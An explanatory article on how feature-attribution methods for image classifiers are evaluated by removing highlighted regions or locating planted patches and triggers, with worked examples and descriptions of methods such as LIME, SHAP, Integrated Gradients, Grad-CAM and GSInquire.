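# How explanation methods for image classifiers are tested by their effect on the model's decisions, and which methods do best

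## What a decision-impact test measures

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds or diseases visible on a chest X-ray. The network learns from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rules it uses. Feature-attribution methods try to partly explain its answer by scoring each pixel or region for its importance to that answer. The scores usually appear as a heatmap laid over the picture. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are among the best-known methods. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two typical uses. A clinician checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looks for the irrelevant detail that misled a classifier. A wrong heatmap can lead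 the clinician to trust a diagnosis for the wrong reasons, or the developer to fix the wrong problem.

Decision-impact tests measure how well an attribution method identifies the parts of an image that affect the network's decision. Some tests remove the part that the method marked as important, run the network again and record whether its answer changes. Others add a known cause of error to the image and record whether the method marks it. These tests do not measure whether a heatmap changes the decisions of the person reading it.

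### From class scores to an attribution map

For each picture a classifier computes one number per class, the class score or logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $s_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

A model's confidence in a class is the probability it assigns to that class, and its decision is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a heron standing in reeds, and its scores are 4 for heron, 3 for crane and 0.5 for boat. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 72% for heron, 26% for crane and 2% for boat, so the decision is "heron".

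An attribution method takes a model, an image and one class, and returns an attribution map, a set of scores for the image's pixels. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* that all three inputs matter. For example, the map for "crane" on the heron photograph need not resemble the map for "heron". Some methods produce fine maps, which score single pixels, while others produce coarse maps, which score whole regions, sometimes superpixels (groups of adjacent, similar pixels treated as one unit).

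*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the input's features. If a map highlights the beak in a photo of a heron, it is therefore a claim that those pixels mattered to the model's "heron" prediction for that photo. The claim doesn't extend to herons in general or to the model's predictions for other images.

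### Why looking at the map does not settle the matter

Seeing that a map's bright area covers the bird in an image does little to prove that the map is right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier or training data, and its output closely resembled the maps of several popular methods. They then replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even though the network had lost everything it had learned. In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized.

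Explanation maps can still resemble the originals after part of the model is randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a network that recognises crop diseases, randomising the final classifier layer and then the last block of feature layers as well. Maps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages over noisy copies of the image, kept rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.81 with the originals.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the 2018 failures on these randomisation checks may come from the tasks the networks had learned rather than from the attribution methods. Their argument weakens the 2018 findings about particular methods, but it gives no reason to go back to judging explanations by eye.

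A map can pass the check and still be wrong. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier whose output cannot depend on the bottom 24% of the image, by fixing weights at zero. It still classified well, with the correct class among its top five answers 87% of the time. They gave it pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the bottom strip, so a viewer would have no reason to doubt a map that highlighted either animal. Grad-CAM, which had passed the 2018 checks, highlighted the bottom strip too, and the strip held about 22% of the map's total magnitude, measured as a ratio of norms.

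An attribution map can't be checked against a correct map, because none exists. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) points out that nobody knows which input features are in fact important to a model. Attribution methods are needed because people can't read this off the model's weights.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the data

A decision-impact test is meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model uses to make its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

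This rules out some measures that seem natural. One is to compare attribution maps with records of where people look. *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (Lin, Shafiee and colleagues, 2019) objects that this assumes, often wrongly, that networks decide as people do. Another is to compare maps with outlines drawn by experts. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) scored five attribution methods on eleven networks this way, and in some cases the network predicted well while its maps hardly matched the outlined region. The comparison can't show whether such maps are wrong or whether they correctly reveal that the network relies on something outside the outline, which a developer would want to know.

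Measuring whether people work better with the explanations also doesn't show whether the explanations reflect how the classifier makes its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, even though the heatmaps would reflect nothing the classifier did.

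Being faithful to the model also differs from being faithful to the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. One way of computing SHAP scores gave body mass index no credit. Another, which accounts for correlations between features, gave it credit because body mass index is correlated with features the model did use.

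Each version suits a different purpose. When the team reset loan applicants' top-ranked features to average values, the model's predicted risk of default fell much faster with the first version's rankings. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, the second version recovered more of the 40. Someone looking for genes wants to know what is informative in the data, regardless of which model uses it. Decision-impact tests concern importance to one trained model, and the loan experiment is close to being such a test.

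### Removing what the map marks

Jacovi and Goldberg describe heatmaps as claims, which means people can test them. If a region was decisive, removing it should change the decision.

Lin, Shafiee and colleagues describe the test this way. A network $N$ receives an image $x$ and returns a decision $y$ with confidence $z$. An attribution method $M$ produces a map, which is reduced to a critical region $c = M(x, N)$, the part of the image the method marks as decisive. The experimenter removes that region to get $x' = x - c$, runs the unchanged network on $x'$, and compares the new decision $y'$ and confidence $z'$ with the old ones.

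Suppose one method's critical region on the heron photograph is a rectangle of 80 by 90 pixels around the bird, about 14% of the image. The experimenter fills it with grey and reruns the classifier. Confidence in "heron" drops from 72% to 29% and confidence in "crane" rises to 53%, so the decision changes. A second method marks an equally large rectangle of reeds. When only the reeds are grey, the classifier's decision is still "heron", with 67% confidence. The first method passes on this image and the second fails, and the test doesn't require anyone to label the important parts of the heron.

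One image is weak evidence, so testers repeat the procedure over hundreds and report the share of images affected or the average effect. The Impact Score, for instance, is the share of images for which the model's decision changes, or its confidence falls by at least half, when the critical region is removed.

### Planting a cause and looking for it

The other design works around the lack of a correct map by creating cases where the experimenter already knows most of what a correct map should show. There are two common ways to plant a known cause of the model's decision.

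An adversarial patch is a visible pattern optimised to make a model misclassify images that contain it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made such patterns by pasting a candidate into many training images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting its pixels step by step to raise the probability of a chosen class. A standard network classified their photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch next to the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The attack targets a network that has already been trained and does not change its weights.

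Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted a trigger in networks through their training images. They stamped a simple pattern on some of the images, labelled all the stamped ones with one fixed wrong class, and trained the networks on the mixture. The networks classify ordinary images as usual but assign stamped ones to the planted class. In the paper's opening example, a yellow square in the corner makes a network classify a photograph of a harvester as a "tench", a kind of fish, and the attribution map for that answer highlights the hay.

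With either kind of cause in place, the experimenter has the method explain the wrong decision and measures how well the critical region fits the planted area. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Lin, Shafiee and colleagues average it over images with adversarial patches and call the result Impact Coverage.

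In the heron image, the experimenter pastes a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, optimised for "boat", into the top left corner, and the classifier now labels the image "boat" with 95% confidence. One method's explanation for "boat" marks a square of the same size, but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two squares share 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the intersection over union is 0.5. A method that still marks the bird scores 0. The score penalises regions that are too large as well as those that are too small. A square of 120 by 120 pixels containing the whole patch scores 3,600 divided by 14,400, or 0.25, and so does a region that covers a quarter of the patch and nothing else.

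Comparisons with expert outlines use the same formula, and Sarpong and Commey warn that a method can score perfectly on them and still be unfaithful. An outline shows where a person thinks the evidence is, whereas a patch is known to have changed the model's output. The patch is still an imperfect reference because, as Gevaert and colleagues note, the model might have changed its answer with only part of the patch present.

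### What the tester has to decide

An attribution map gives every pixel a score, so the tester must decide where the critical region ends. One option is to use a fixed share of the image. In patch tests, Gevaert and colleagues take as many top-scoring pixels as the patch covers, while Lin, Lee and Celik draw a rectangle around the brightest part of the map. The region's size can change the test result. If the first method's region on the heron photograph had been the beak alone, greying it out might have lowered confidence only from 72% to 53% and left the decision unchanged, so the same map would have failed the test.

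Removing pixels also requires replacement values, because a network must have a number at every pixel. Testers use grey, the dataset's average colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the original, or content from an image generator. Whatever they choose, the resulting image may be unlike those the model was trained on, and the model's response to it may be arbitrary. Measuring overlap with a planted cause requires no replacement values, because nothing is removed.

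Tests also differ in their scoring rules. The strict Impact Score counts only changed decisions, while the ordinary one also counts a halving of confidence. The beak scores zero under both, but would score 19 percentage points under a rule that measured the fall in confidence. For deletion and insertion scores, the tester removes or restores pixels in order of importance, instead of testing a single region, and takes the area under the curve of the model's output. Such rules normally track the class the model first chose, so when the heron photograph is reclassified as a "crane", the score uses the 29% left for "heron", not the 53% for "crane".

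Shanklin and colleagues describe a decision-impact test by which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, what response counts in an explanation's favour, and how the tester combines the results. They proved that these choices can reverse a ranking. For the same model, image and output, any two of three established criteria can give opposite rankings of two explanations by faithfulness.

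## How the tested methods build their explanations

Attribution methods fall into a few families. Some cover parts of the image and record how the model's output changes. Others compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and still others combine the patterns that a network's last layers respond to. A method's family largely determines how much access to the model it needs, how many times it has to run the model, and whether it scores single pixels or whole regions.

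Lin, Shafiee and colleagues sort the methods into two groups. Proxy methods fit a simple second model to the network's outputs and explain that model instead, so they can treat the network as a black box. Direct methods use the network's internal activations and gradients. This division is useful but doesn't cover every method. Occlusion, for instance, needs only the network's outputs but doesn't fit a second model.

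In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class being explained, and $\phi_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, which may be a pixel or a superpixel. Many methods need a reference image $x'$, often plain black, to represent the absence of information. A forward pass through the network computes the class scores, and a backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the derivative of one score with respect to every input number. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 such numbers, so a backward pass takes far less computation than changing each number in turn and rerunning the network.

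### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion is the simplest method. It slides a patch over the image and records how much the class score falls at each position. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ replaced by a reference value, then

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}).$$

A grey square of 32 by 32 pixels that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 positions in each direction on the heron photograph, so the map takes 169 runs, plus one for the uncovered image. Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals, but it covers only one place at a time. If the photograph showed two herons and either was enough for the answer "heron", covering them one at a time would change little, and both would get low scores.

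RISE covers many places at once. It draws $N$ random masks, runs the model on each masked image, and gives each pixel roughly the average output over the runs in which that pixel was visible:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N p}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\!\left(x_{z^{(n)}}\right) z_i^{(n)}.$$

Here $z_i^{(n)}$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves pixel $i$ visible and 0 if the pixel is hidden, $x_{z^{(n)}}$ is the masked image, and $p$ is the probability that a pixel stays visible. RISE makes each mask by enlarging a small random grid to the size of the image, giving the mask soft edges. The resulting map is therefore coarse, even though every pixel has its own score.

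Other methods search for a good mask instead of averaging over random ones. Sarpong and Commey describe "meaningful perturbations", which adjust a smooth mask step by step to lower the class score as far as possible while hiding little of the image. "Extremal perturbations" fix the mask's area in advance, so there is no need to choose how heavily to penalise its size. Another variant, FIDO-CA, fills the hidden area with content from an image generator so that the altered picture still looks like a photograph. All of these methods run the classifier many times for each image. Dabkowski and Gal avoided this by training a second network to predict the mask directly, but that network also needs to be checked.

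### LIME

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear formula to the model's behaviour on altered copies of one image. It first divides the image into superpixels. It then makes many copies, switches off a random selection of superpixels in each by putting in a reference value, and runs the model on every copy. For each copy, a list $z$ of ones and zeros records which superpixels were on. LIME then looks for the linear formula $g$ that best predicts the model's output from $z$:

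$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(x_z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i.$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the formula simple. Each coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of one superpixel. *Quantifying the Performance of Explainability Algorithms* (Lin, 2020) used ridge regression for the fit, which penalises large coefficients.

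Suppose LIME runs the classifier on 1,000 altered copies of the heron photograph, with each superpixel visible in about half of them, and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities of "heron". The probability averages 45% in the copies that show the beak and 30% in those that hide it. With equal weights and no penalty, the beak's coefficient would be about 0.15. The actual weights and penalty change this number somewhat, as does the random choice of copies, so two people can get different LIME maps for the same prediction without either making a mistake.

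### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In attribution, the members are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then the average amount by which adding it raises the output, over every order in which the $d$ features could arrive:

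$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate Shapley values with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the reference. An absent input is set to 0, so the output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever input is added first therefore contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each input ½. Occlusion would give each input a score of 1, because removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Its scores would add up to 2, although the output at $(1,1)$ is only 1 higher than at the reference. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the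 output for the reference, a property called completeness.

"Present" and "absent" can have different meanings. Methods for images usually give absent features reference values, regardless of the rest of the picture, but they can instead fill in values that are likely given the remaining features. The two kinds of SHAP score that Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared on mortality and loan data differ in this choice.

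The bigger practical problem is that an exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. With 50 superpixels, that takes more than a million billion runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of those sets. Its procedure closely resembles LIME's: switch features on and off, run the model, and fit a linear formula. It differs in dropping the penalty and in using a specific weight for each mask $z$, where $|z|$ is the number of features that are on:

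$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}.$$

The weight is largest for masks that leave nearly all features on or nearly all off. With 50 features, a mask with one feature on has a weight of 0.02, while a mask with 25 on has a weight below 10⁻¹⁵. The formula gives an infinite weight for the completely empty and completely full masks, so KernelSHAP requires the fit to match the model exactly for those two. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, proved that a fit over all possible masks gives the exact Shapley values. In the two-input example, only the two masks with one input on are left to fit. The model outputs 0 for both, but the scores must add up to 1, so the best fit again gives each input a score of ½. When KernelSHAP uses only a sample of masks, its scores are estimates.

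"SHAP" refers to a family of methods that work quite differently. KernelSHAP can explain any model from its outputs alone, whereas DeepSHAP, described below, needs access to a neural network's internals. Lin, Shafiee and colleagues call the version they tested just "SHAP", though they class it as a proxy method.

### Gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT

The plain gradient method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel as that pixel's importance, usually without its sign:

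$$\phi_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

It needs one forward run and one backward pass. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which can be very different from the effect of removing the pixel. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0 reduces the output from 0.993 to 0, but the gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034 because the curve is almost flat there. This problem is called saturation. Similarly, when a network already gives "heron" a very high score, small changes to the beak's pixels may barely affect that score.

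Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, and they can change abruptly between two nearly identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the image many times and averages the gradients:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\left|\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right|\right].$$

Keeping the signs of the gradients makes their average easier to interpret, because it is then exactly the gradient of a smoothed model whose output at $x$ is the average of $f$ over noisy copies of $x$. This doesn't hold when SmoothGrad takes absolute values. The user chooses the amount of noise, and more noise gives a steadier map that is less informative about the original image. VarGrad uses the same procedure but reports the variance of the gradients instead of their average.

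DeepLIFT deals with saturation by comparing two complete runs of the network, one on the image and one on the reference. For each unit it computes a multiplier, the change in the unit's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. (This is its "Rescale" rule. A second rule, "RevealCancel", handles effects that cancel each other out.) DeepLIFT then chains the multipliers backwards through the network, much as a backward pass chains derivatives, and multiplies the result by the change in the pixel:

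$$m_{x_i y}=\sum_h m_{x_i h}\,m_{h y},\qquad \phi_i=m_{x_i y}\,(x_i-x_i').$$

Here $h$ runs over the units between pixel $x_i$ and the output $y$. If a single unit computes the saturated function above and the reference is 0, the multiplier is 0.993 and the whole change in output is attributed to the input. The calculation still takes about as much computation as a single gradient. DeepSHAP repeats it with several reference images and averages the results to approximate Shapley values. The approximation is exact for a linear model, but not in general for image classifiers.

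Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output. It starts with the class score and splits it at each unit among that unit's inputs, in proportion to how much each contributed. Let $q_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, meaning the input's value times the weight of the connection, and let $R_j$ be the share of the score that unit $j$ received. Input $i$ then gets

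$$R_i=\sum_j R_j\,\frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_k q_{kj}}.$$

Users often choose different rules for different layers, so "LRP" covers many procedures. One common version gives the same map as gradient times input if the network has no bias terms (constants added at each unit) and uses ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

### Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients

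Integrated Gradients avoids saturation in another way. It moves in a straight line from the reference image to the real one, computes the gradient at each step, and adds the gradients up:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a black reference, the steps are progressively brighter copies of the photograph. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Like Shapley values, the scores satisfy completeness, because the small changes in output along the line from the reference to the photograph add up to the total change.

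For $x_1x_2$ with reference $(0,0)$, the line consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on this line, so

$$\phi_1=(1-0)\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12,$$

and $\phi_2$ is ½ as well. The plain gradient at $(1,1)$ would give each input 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here, but not always. For $x_1x_2^2$ with the same reference, the Shapley values are still ½ each, because the output is still 0 unless both inputs are present. Integrated Gradients gives $\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13$ to $x_1$ and $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac23$ to $x_2$, because it also takes account of how steeply the output rises on the way.

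The scores depend heavily on the reference. If it is $(1,0)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the score for $x_1x_2$ goes entirely to $x_2$, because the first input is the same in the reference and the real point, which makes its factor $x_1-x_1'$ zero. For the same reason, black pixels in a photograph always score zero when the reference is black. If the network recognises herons partly by the black stripe behind the eye, Integrated Gradients can't give the stripe's black pixels any credit.

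Expected Gradients replaces the single reference with an average over training images:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

To estimate this, the method draws a training image $x'$ from the dataset $D$ and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and blends the training image with the heron photograph. With $\alpha=0.3$, the blend is 30% heron photograph and 70% training image. The method then computes the gradient for the blend, multiplies it by the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures, and averages the results over many draws. The black stripe now gets a score whenever the training image is lighter there. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the heron photograph and the average output for training images.

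For the two-input function, suppose the training data contained only the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, equally often. The first reference gives scores of (½, ½) and the second gives (0, 1), so Expected Gradients averages them to (¼, ¾). Gevaert and colleagues list the method as needing $n$ times $m$ model runs, for $n$ steps towards the image from each of $m$ references. Drawing a single random $\alpha$ per reference reduces this to one gradient per draw but makes the estimate noisier. GradientSHAP, another member of the SHAP family, uses the same formula.

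Other variants of Integrated Gradients change the path or score segments of the image instead of single pixels. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Guided Integrated Gradients adapts the path to the model's gradients. XRAI computes ordinary Integrated Gradients, then divides the image into segments and gives each one the average score of its pixels.

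### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method with an altered backward pass. An ordinary backward pass lets the signal through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active in the forward run. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal if it is negative. If $a$ is the input to the unit and $r$ is the signal arriving from above, the unit passes on

$$r\cdot\mathbf{1}[a>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[r>0],$$

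where each $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. One forward run and one altered backward pass give a fine map, usually with crisp outlines.

The result is no longer the model's gradient, though. For example, a network might have two identical ReLU units that both receive the input $x$, and output three times the first unit minus twice the second. For positive $x$, this network returns $x$, so its gradient is $3-2=1$. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative part and returns 3. For a network that computes the same function with a single ReLU unit, it returns 1. The map therefore depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes.

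### Grad-CAM and its relatives

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of on the pixels. Such a layer contains a stack of small grids, called channels or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The cells of a grid correspond to places in the image. Write $A^k_{uv}$ for the value of channel $k$ in cell $(u,v)$, $f_c$ for the score of class $c$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the class score over its cells. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

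$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L^c_{uv}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_{uv}\Bigr).$$

Grad-CAM then enlarges the map $L^c$ to the size of the image. If the map has 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel image, so the smooth blobs in the heatmap come from only 49 numbers. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which can stop at the chosen layer.

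Averaging the gradient discards information about where in the grid the channel mattered. Suppose a channel has two cells, with values 2 and 3 and gradients 1 and 0. The average gradient is ½, so Grad-CAM scores the cells 1 and 1.5. It marks the second cell more strongly, even though small changes to that cell have no effect on the model's score. This is why Grad-CAM highlighted the strip that Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau's classifier could not use. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 2 and 0.

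Most of the other relatives also differ in how they weight the channels:

- Grad-CAM++ averages the gradients unevenly and emphasises positive ones, so that several objects of the same class can all show up.
- Score-CAM uses no gradients. It turns each channel into a soft mask, lays it over the image, and takes the channel's weight from the class score of the masked picture.
- Ablation-CAM sets one channel at a time to zero and uses the relative fall in the class score as the weight.
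- Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern of variation across the channels and ignores the class score, so it produces the same map for "heron" and "crane".
- LayerCAM combines maps from several layers, including earlier ones with finer grids.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM run the network once for every channel. The ResNet-18 that Gevaert and colleagues used for their larger images has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail with less computation by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

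### GSInquire

GSInquire is much harder to describe because the papers that use it give only an outline. DarwinAI, the Canadian start-up that developed it, called it a proprietary technique in a press release, *Explaining Explainability* (2019). *COVID-Net* (Wang, Lin and Wong, 2020) gives the fullest account and uses GSInquire to check a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

GSInquire grew out of a system for designing neural networks automatically, which has two parts. A generator $\mathcal{G}$, with adjustable parameters $\theta_{\mathcal{G}}$, produces networks. An inquisitor $\mathcal{I}$ probes those networks, observes their responses, and proposes changes to the generator's parameters. To explain a decision, Wang and colleagues set up the pair so that the generated network is identical to the one under study. The inquisitor feeds the image $x$ into it, observes how selected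 parts of the network respond, and updates itself. It then proposes a parameter change $\Delta\theta_{\mathcal{G}}$, and a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ converts this change into an explanation in the space of the image:

$$z(x;N_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathcal{T}(\Delta\theta_{\mathcal{G}}),$$

where $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the network under study. The idea seems to be that the changes the inquisitor would make to the network, after watching it process the image, reveal which parts of the image mattered.

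The account omits too much for anyone to rebuild the method from it. It doesn't specify $\mathcal{T}$, the step that produces the explanation. It also leaves out how the inquisitor updates itself, how it selects the parts of the network to probe, and how many runs the process takes.

The citations for GSInquire don't lead to an algorithm. *TB-Net*, a paper on detecting tuberculosis in X-rays, repeats the outline and credits the method to Lin, Shafiee and colleagues. They tested GSInquire but gave no algorithm, citing *FermiNets* by Wong, Shafiee and colleagues (2018). That paper introduces the generator and inquisitor as a way to design small, efficient networks, and never mentions GSInquire or explaining a decision about an image. Lin's 2020 thesis extends the comparison of methods but leaves out GSInquire. It covers LIME, SHAP and Expected Gradients, and says one reason for choosing them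 was that their original authors' code was publicly available.

The papers describe the output more clearly. According to *COVIDNet-CT* (2020), which applied the method to CT scans, GSInquire identifies specific critical factors instead of producing a heatmap of varying importance. On images, these factors are marked regions, so the output is already close to a critical region, whereas with other methods the tester has to extract one from a map. *SolderNet* (2022), on inspecting solder joints in electronics, says the method works from the network's activation signals, so it does need access to the network's internals. *SolderNet* also adds a heatmap inside each region to show which aspects of it matter most.

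### Coarse and fine maps

Methods that compute a derivative or a multiplier for every pixel produce fine maps, which often look like scattered dots. On colour images, these methods return three scores per pixel, one for each colour, and Gevaert and colleagues average these into one. Occlusion, RISE, LIME, and Grad-CAM and its relatives produce coarse maps, in which neighbouring pixels have the same or similar scores.

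A method's formula doesn't always determine how finely it divides the image. KernelSHAP can score single pixels if the features are defined as pixels, but on photographs this usually takes so many masks that superpixels are the only realistic choice. A fine map can be made coarser afterwards, as XRAI does, but making a coarse map finer is harder because a map built from 49 cells contains no information about single pixels.

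In the table, one run means a forward pass plus any backward pass that goes with it. Most of the run counts come from Gevaert and colleagues, who caution that methods with the same formula for the number of runs can differ widely in practice. For example, DeepSHAP usually needs far fewer samples than KernelSHAP or LIME.

| Family | Method | Access to the model | Cost in model runs | Grain of the map |
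|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | Occlusion | Outputs only | One per patch position, plus one | Coarse |
| Covering | RISE | Outputs only | One per random mask | Coarse |
| Linear fit | LIME | Outputs only | One per altered copy | Coarse (superpixels) |
| Linear fit, Shapley | KernelSHAP | Outputs only | One per sampled mask; $2^d$ for exact values | Usually coarse on photographs |
| Gradient | Plain gradient, gradient times input | Gradients | 1 | Fine |
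| Gradient | SmoothGrad, VarGrad | Gradients | One per noisy copy | Fine |
| Gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Altered backward pass | 1 | Fine |
| Gradient | DeepLIFT | Internal activations and weights | About 1, plus a run on the reference | Fine |
| Gradient, Shapley | DeepSHAP | Internal activations and weights | About one per reference image | Fine |
| Gradient along a path | Integrated Gradients | Gradients | One per step | Fine |
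| Gradient along a path | XRAI | Gradients | One per step | Coarse (segments) |
| Gradient along a path | Expected Gradients | Gradients | Steps times reference images, or one per random draw | Fine |
| CAM | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM | A convolutional layer and its gradients | 1 | Coarse |
| CAM | Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | A convolutional layer | One per channel | Coarse |
| Generator and inquisitor | GSInquire | Internal activations | Not published | Marked regions |

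## The Impact Score for removing a highlighted region

Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) tested four of these methods (LIME, SHAP, Expected Gradients and GSInquire) in *Explaining with Impact*, another version of their *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* Each method marked regions on the same photographs, and the researchers removed those regions to see how the classifier's answers changed. They summed up each method's results in a single percentage, the Impact Score.

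### How the score counts images

An image counts towards the Impact Score if removing its critical region changes the network's decision, or if the network keeps its decision with at most half of its earlier confidence. For $n$ images,

$$I=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,y_i'\neq y_i\ \text{ or }\ z_i'\le\tau z_i\,\bigr],\qquad \tau=0.5,$$

where $y_i$ and $z_i$ are the decision and the confidence for image $i$ before the removal, and $y_i'$ and $z_i'$ are those after it. The strict Impact Score leaves out the condition on confidence:

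$$I_{\text{strict}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,y_i'\neq y_i\,\bigr].$$

Lin and colleagues describe the condition as a confidence that "changes by τ%", which would include a rise, but their formula counts only falls. They chose a threshold of 0.5, meaning the network has lost half its confidence, and report no results for other thresholds.

Every image that counts towards the strict score also counts towards the ordinary one, so the strict score cannot be higher. The difference between the two is the share of images on which the network's decision stayed the same but its confidence fell by at least half.

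Suppose an experimenter removes one method's critical regions from four photographs and gets these results:

| Photograph | Confidence before | Confidence in the same class after | Strongest other class after | Ordinary score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 72% | 29% | Crane, 53% | Counts | Counts |
| Fire engine | 90% | 42% | Tow truck, 20% | Counts | Does not count |
| Norfolk terrier | 48% | 46% | Norwich terrier, 49% | Counts | Counts |
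| Teapot | 95% | 60% | Coffee pot, 25% | Does not count | Does not count |

Three of the four photographs count, so the Impact Score is 75%. The decision changed on two, so the strict score is 50%.

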